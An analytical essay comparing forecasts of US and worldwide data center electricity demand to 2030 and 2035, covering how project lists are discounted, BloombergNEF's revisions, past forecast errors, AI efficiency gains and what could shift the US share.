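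Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab forecast that US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, nearly three times their 2025 figure, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Shorter lifetimes for AI chips would lower the central forecast to 590 TWh, and fewer equipment installations would lower it to 578 TWh. Higher idle power and utilization for AI servers would raise it to 782 TWh. These two factors affect the forecast more than the number of graphics chips companies buy, since the scenario with extra chips adds only 15 TWh.

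Smith and colleagues estimate that the 649 TWh would be 11.8% of US electricity use in 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The 11.8% figure implies a national total of about 5,500 TWh, 31% more than the US used in 2025. Data centers would account for 415 TWh of the increase, so all other use would have to grow by about 22% within five years. That seems high, given that total demand grew by about 2% in 2025 and data centers accounted for half of that growth. If all other use grew by 1% a year, 649 TWh would be 13.5% of the 2030 total.

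BloombergNEF expects faster growth. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a November report commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies, puts worldwide data center demand at 2,354 TWh in 2035, or 7% of all electricity. That is almost twice the IEA's Base Case and 44% above Lift-Off. The two organizations start from nearly the same place, since BloombergNEF (2026) estimated in May that data centers used 500 TWh in 2025. (The same press release gives 1,114 TWh for 2050 and calls it both 3.6% and a tenth of world demand. Those figures can't all be right, and the 1,114 TWh probably belongs to an earlier year.)

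For the US, BloombergNEF forecasts capacity of 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) gives the corresponding shares of national electricity as 12% and 20%, compared with 5.9% now. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) has a lower baseline and a separate case for high growth:

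| Forecast | Share of US electricity, 2030 | Share of US electricity, 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, baseline | 10% | 12% |
| Smith and colleagues | 11.8% (9.5% to 15.3%) | not given |
| BloombergNEF, as reported by TechSpot | 12% | 20% |
| Rhodium Group, high growth | 14% | 18% |

The forecasts for 2030 are fairly close. By 2035, BloombergNEF's central forecast is higher than Rhodium's high one.

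### Why 69% is the wrong answer

Berkeley Lab's 2030 forecast for the US (649 TWh) is inconsistent with the IEA's forecast for the world (945 TWh), even though the IEA borrowed the lab's method and the two agree closely on how much American data centers use today. Dividing the first forecast by the second gives a US share of 69%, which would leave 296 TWh for every other country. The IEA expects China and Europe alone to use 391 TWh in 2030 (277 TWh and 114 TWh).

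The 69% also depends on the scenarios used. Dividing Berkeley Lab's high figure for the US by the IEA's Headwinds figure for the world gives 101%.

The IEA and Berkeley Lab expect very different growth in the US. The IEA's US forecast for 2030 is 426 TWh, which is below the bottom of Berkeley Lab's range. A forecaster who expected US data centers to use 649 TWh would also have to forecast a larger world total.

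Within the IEA's Base Case, the calculation is simple:

| | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Share in 2025 | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 224 | 426 | 46% | 45% |
| China | 117 | 277 | 24% | 29% |
| Europe | 72 | 114 | 15% | 12% |
| World | 485 | 945 | | |

The US share falls by one percentage point even though American consumption almost doubles, because Chinese consumption grows by 137%. The gap between American and Chinese consumption widens from 107 to 149 TWh, but the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5.

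The Chinese government reports that the country's data centers used 170 TWh in 2025, not 117. If their use grew from 170 TWh at the IEA's rate, it would reach about 402 TWh in 2030, nearly as much as the IEA expects for the US, and the US share would be about 40%. Berkeley Lab's forecast would still put the US well ahead, so the future ranking depends on which US forecast is more accurate as well as on the Chinese data.

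BloombergNEF's US forecast is in gigawatts and its world forecast is in terawatt-hours, so calculating the US share requires a conversion. Its 2025 figures, 84 GW and 500 TWh, imply a load factor of 68%. At that rate, the 194 GW forecast for the US in 2035 would use about 1,155 TWh, or 49% of the 2,354 TWh forecast for the world.

The 68% is higher than the IEA's figure of about half, but the two organizations seem to define capacity differently. BloombergNEF's 84 GW is close to the 82 GW the IEA gives for computing equipment without cooling. Dividing the IEA's 485 TWh by that smaller capacity also gives 68%. The ratio should fall as cooling becomes more efficient, and the IEA's figures for the US imply about 60% in 2030. At 60%, BloombergNEF's 194 GW would use 1,020 TWh, or 43% of the firm's world total.

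BloombergNEF puts data centers at 5.9% of US electricity use in 2025. That is about 248 TWh, or half of the 500 TWh it gives for data centers worldwide. Its forecasts therefore imply that the US share will stay flat or fall, even though US data center consumption more than quadruples. This rough result combines three of the firm's publications from the same year.

Another BloombergNEF figure, 1,935 TWh, appears to be the demand that the world's data centers would add by 2033, not their total demand. 钟 (2026), in *数据中心用电量预计2035年翻四倍*, a report on a Chinese technology site, describes it as added demand, while TechSpot presents it as what the world's data centers could require. The arithmetic supports 钟's description. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) includes a scenario in which chip sales alone determine construction and the world adds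 325 GW between 2023 and 2033. At a load factor of 68%, that added capacity would use 1,936 TWh a year.

### From a list of projects to a forecast

A project-based forecast starts with the data centers already running and adds those that companies have announced. The forecaster assigns each project a size, an opening date and a probability of being built, then adds up the expected capacity for each year and uses a load factor to convert it to electricity use. Estimating the probabilities takes the most judgment, because lists of projects contain far more capacity than companies will build.

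Duplicate requests are one reason. Suppose a company wants a 500-megawatt data center and asks three utilities for a connection, planning to accept the fastest offer. The three queues then contain 1,500 megawatts, and the company will withdraw two of the requests when it chooses. Utility Dive reports that analysts expect a significant amount of proposed capacity to disappear because of duplicates and chip shortages. In Texas, data centers have requested 160 gigawatts of connections, which the IEA says is twice the capacity of all the hyperscale and colocation data centers in the world.

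Other projects are speculative. A developer with land near a power line can announce a campus before securing a tenant, funding or equipment. BloombergNEF found that companies with no history of building data centers were developing 52 of the 100 largest American projects, which add up to 87 GW. Experienced developers are also attempting much bigger sites than before. The median project among the 100 was 8.7 times as large as anything its developer had delivered, compared with 2.1 times in early 2015.

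Campuses that do open may never fill, because an announcement usually covers every planned phase and the later ones depend on whether customers come. Duplicates are much less of a problem in forecasts based on server shipments, such as the IEA's, because a manufacturer sells each server only once. But those forecasts depend on sales projections that reach only a few years ahead.

The Uptime Institute's January 2026 analysis of data centers above 100 megawatts is a good example of how to discount a list. It keeps 25% of the proposed capacity, split here by region:

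| 2025 proposals | North America | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 144 GW | 37 GW |
| Half go ahead | 72 GW | 18 GW |
| Half of those reach planned power | 36 GW | 9 GW |
| Annual use at a 50% to 80% load factor | 158 to 253 TWh | 40 to 64 TWh |

The record of older proposals supports discounting newer ones heavily. The Uptime Institute found that 48% of the projects announced between 2021 and 2024 were uncertain, delayed or stalled. Another 37% were moving ahead but not yet operating, and only 12% had opened their early phases. Developers had formally canceled just 3%, so a forecaster who removed only canceled projects would keep nearly all of the doubtful ones.

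The discount may be too large because it counts a campus that reaches half its planned size as zero. If the projects that fell short reached half their planned power on average, the right fraction would be 37.5% instead of 25%, and 68 GW of the 2025 proposals would end up in use instead of 45 GW.

The institute's estimate of an increase of as much as 850 TWh is less conservative than its 25% rule, which it applies only to the 2025 proposals. For older projects still in development, its estimate of 330 to 530 TWh implies about 75 GW, well over half of the total announced from 2021 to 2024.

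If the same percentage of proposed capacity were built in every region, North America would have 80% of the total, which is probably too high. If 20% were built in North America and 40% elsewhere, North America's share would be 66%. The IEA counts only projects that have reached a credible stage, and it estimates that the US accounts for about half of announced additions worldwide. The two lists cover different sites and dates, but the gap suggests that the earliest-stage and least certain proposals are disproportionately in the US.

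### BloombergNEF's 83% revision

In April 2025, BloombergNEF forecast that US data center capacity would be about 78 GW in 2035. It raised the forecast to 106 GW that December and to 194 GW in July 2026, an 83% increase in seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* traces these revisions.

Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) called the December forecast conservative next to those of Goldman Sachs, BCG and McKinsey. *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought* (Marshall, 2025) also noted that the firm tended to expect less growth than other analysts and the federal government.

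BloombergNEF says the biggest reason for its July revision was the growth of the project list. Developers added 101 GW of American projects after December, and the firm raised its 2035 forecast by 88 GW. If it had counted new proposals at the Uptime Institute's 25% rate, they would have added only about 25 GW, for a total of 131 GW. The two firms treat new proposals very differently, but the 88 GW increase doesn't necessarily mean BloombergNEF accepted 87% of them, because it may also have raised its expectations for older projects.

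BloombergNEF's forecast is defensible because it runs to 2035, which gives slow projects time to open. BloombergNEF estimates that big cloud companies take 5.3 years to plan and build a data center and other developers take 8.4 years, so a campus announced in 2025 can look stalled in 2028 and still be running by 2034. But companies other than the big four cloud operators, including first-time developers, account for 138 of the 194 GW.

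We can infer little about the US share from the revision, because BloombergNEF's world forecast for 2035 also rose, from 1,200 TWh in an earlier edition to 2,354 TWh. The revision also doesn't show that the December forecast was wrong, since nobody can check a figure for 2035 yet. 钟 reports that EPRI's forecast has more than doubled since 2024 and that S&P Global raised its own by over a third between October and April. These forecasters all follow the same announcements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

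### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts from around 2000 were far too high. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in Forbes that computers and the internet could use half of America's electricity within a decade. They assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times what most used. Researchers at Berkeley Lab, led by Jonathan Koomey, concluded that Huber and Mills's estimate of the internet's electricity use at the time was about eight times too high. In 2014, by the lab's figures, data centers used about 58 TWh, or 1.5% of US electricity. Huber and Mills also counted home and office computers, but those can't account for the difference between 1.5% and half.

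In the early 2010s, American data centers did far more computing with hardly any more electricity. Companies moved work from half-empty server rooms to large cloud sites, ran several jobs on each server and cut waste in cooling. The fall in average PUE between 2007 and 2014 would by itself have cut electricity use for the same computing by a third.

Forecasters then expected data center electricity use to stay roughly flat. In 2016, Berkeley Lab projected that American data centers would use about 73 TWh in 2020. The lab later estimated that they had already used 76 TWh in 2018 and that they used 176 TWh in 2023. Servers with graphics chips were spreading, and most of the easy efficiency gains had already been made.

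More recent forecasts have been both too low and too high. S&P Global's September 2025 forecast for US capacity at the end of that year was 4% too low, while its consumption forecast was 17% above the figure it later supplied to the Energy Institute. The IEA says that the world's 17% growth in 2025 matched its projections. Berkeley Lab's outlook has also been fairly stable. Its 2024 report gave a range of 6.7% to 12.0% of US electricity for 2028, and a steady path to its new 2030 forecast implies roughly 9% in 2028.

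The forecasts that were far off extended a recent trend, either fast growth in 1999 or flat demand in 2016. Demand is now growing fast, which is a reason to be wary of the highest forecasts for 2035. There is less reason to be wary of forecasts for 2030, because manufacturers have already planned much of the equipment and developers have started many of the buildings.

### Efficiency against growth in use

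Efficiency is improving much faster now than in the 2010s, at least for AI. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Google reported a 33-fold drop for a typical text prompt in the year to May 2025. Much of this comes from better software, some of which needs no new equipment.

Even so, electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025. If every task had needed a tenth as much energy as a year earlier, those sites would have had to do 15 times as many tasks. But the tasks also changed. The IEA estimates that the chips use about 0.05 watt-hours for a short text answer from a medium-sized model, and about 50 watt-hours when an AI agent reasons through a job with several steps.

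That difference determines whether AI needs much electricity. Ten billion text queries a day, about as many as the world's internet searches, would use 3.6 TWh a year at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each. Ten billion agent jobs a day at 50 watt-hours each would use 183 TWh a year, more than all AI-focused data centers used in 2025. Agents can also keep working when nobody is waiting for an answer, so the number of people and the hours in their day no longer limit use.

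Lower costs also encourage more use, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Major AI companies reported that active users tripled and revenue grew fivefold over the past year. The IEA therefore expects AI-focused sites to use about 465 TWh in 2030, three times as much as in 2025, even after allowing for large efficiency gains.

Cooling offers much less room for savings than it did in the 2010s. The IEA puts the average American PUE at 1.30 in 2025, so removing all overhead would save 23% of the electricity. It expects the PUE to fall only to 1.23 by 2030. Future savings have to come mostly from chips and software. If computing use grows more slowly than their efficiency improves, electricity demand could flatten again, as it did in the 2010s.

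### What would raise or lower the US share

The US share depends more on where companies put the equipment than on how much AI grows. The table shows how different changes would affect the IEA's Base Case for 2030. It assumes the US accounts for 34% of ordinary data center use, the share estimated earlier for 2025. The IEA's figure of 426 TWh for the US then implies that the country accounts for 57% of AI-focused use.

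| Change to the Base Case | US (TWh) | World (TWh) | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 945 | 45% |
| AI-focused sites use 20% less everywhere | 373 | 852 | 44% |
| AI-focused sites use 50% more everywhere | 558 | 1,178 | 47% |
| The US hosts 72% of AI-focused use | 498 | 945 | 53% |
| A quarter of US growth never happens | 376 | 895 | 42% |
| A quarter of US growth moves abroad | 376 | 945 | 40% |

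Chip supply is the strongest reason to expect a higher US share. The US has 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022, and the IEA's forecast seems to require the US share of AI electricity to fall well below that. China's less efficient chips may explain some of the difference. But China can reach the IEA's 277 TWh only if it gets enough chips, and export controls make that harder. The IEA also notes that Chinese officials have warned against overbuilding and that developers there have canceled many projects.

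A worldwide chip shortage would have a less certain effect on the US share. The IEA cites analysts who think current production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. American companies can outbid most others for scarce chips, so a shortage might raise the US share while lowering the global total.

But grid connections could limit US growth. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centers in a year. If that pace doesn't improve, developers will need 48 GW of on-site gas generation by 2035 to meet BloombergNEF's forecast. They have announced 124 GW, but BloombergNEF could match only 56% of that to a target opening date.

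In BloombergNEF's scenario based on chip sales, the US adds 207 of the 325 GW of capacity added worldwide by 2033, or 64%. The firm's main forecast has 63 GW less in the US because of limits on energy supply. If all of that capacity went to other countries, the US would add 144 GW, or 44% of the same worldwide total. Companies might also buy fewer chips or replace old ones sooner, so less of the demand would move abroad.

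**Growth in AI use** depends partly on investors. The IEA estimates that data centers will need $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, and the largest technology companies' spending plans for 2026 take up almost all the cash their businesses generate. If AI revenue disappointed lenders, American companies would probably cut back the most, because they are spending the most. The US share would then fall along with total data center electricity use.

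**Building abroad** could change the share quickly, because a few very large campuses can use more electricity than all of a region's existing data centers. In the IEA's Base Case, data centers in the Middle East use only 3 TWh in 2030, but developers have proposed almost 10 GW there. A single one-gigawatt campus, using about 5 TWh a year, would exceed that forecast. If developers built all 10 GW and ran it at half capacity, it would use 44 TWh a year. The US share would then fall to 43% if the sites were additional, or to 40% if they replaced American ones.
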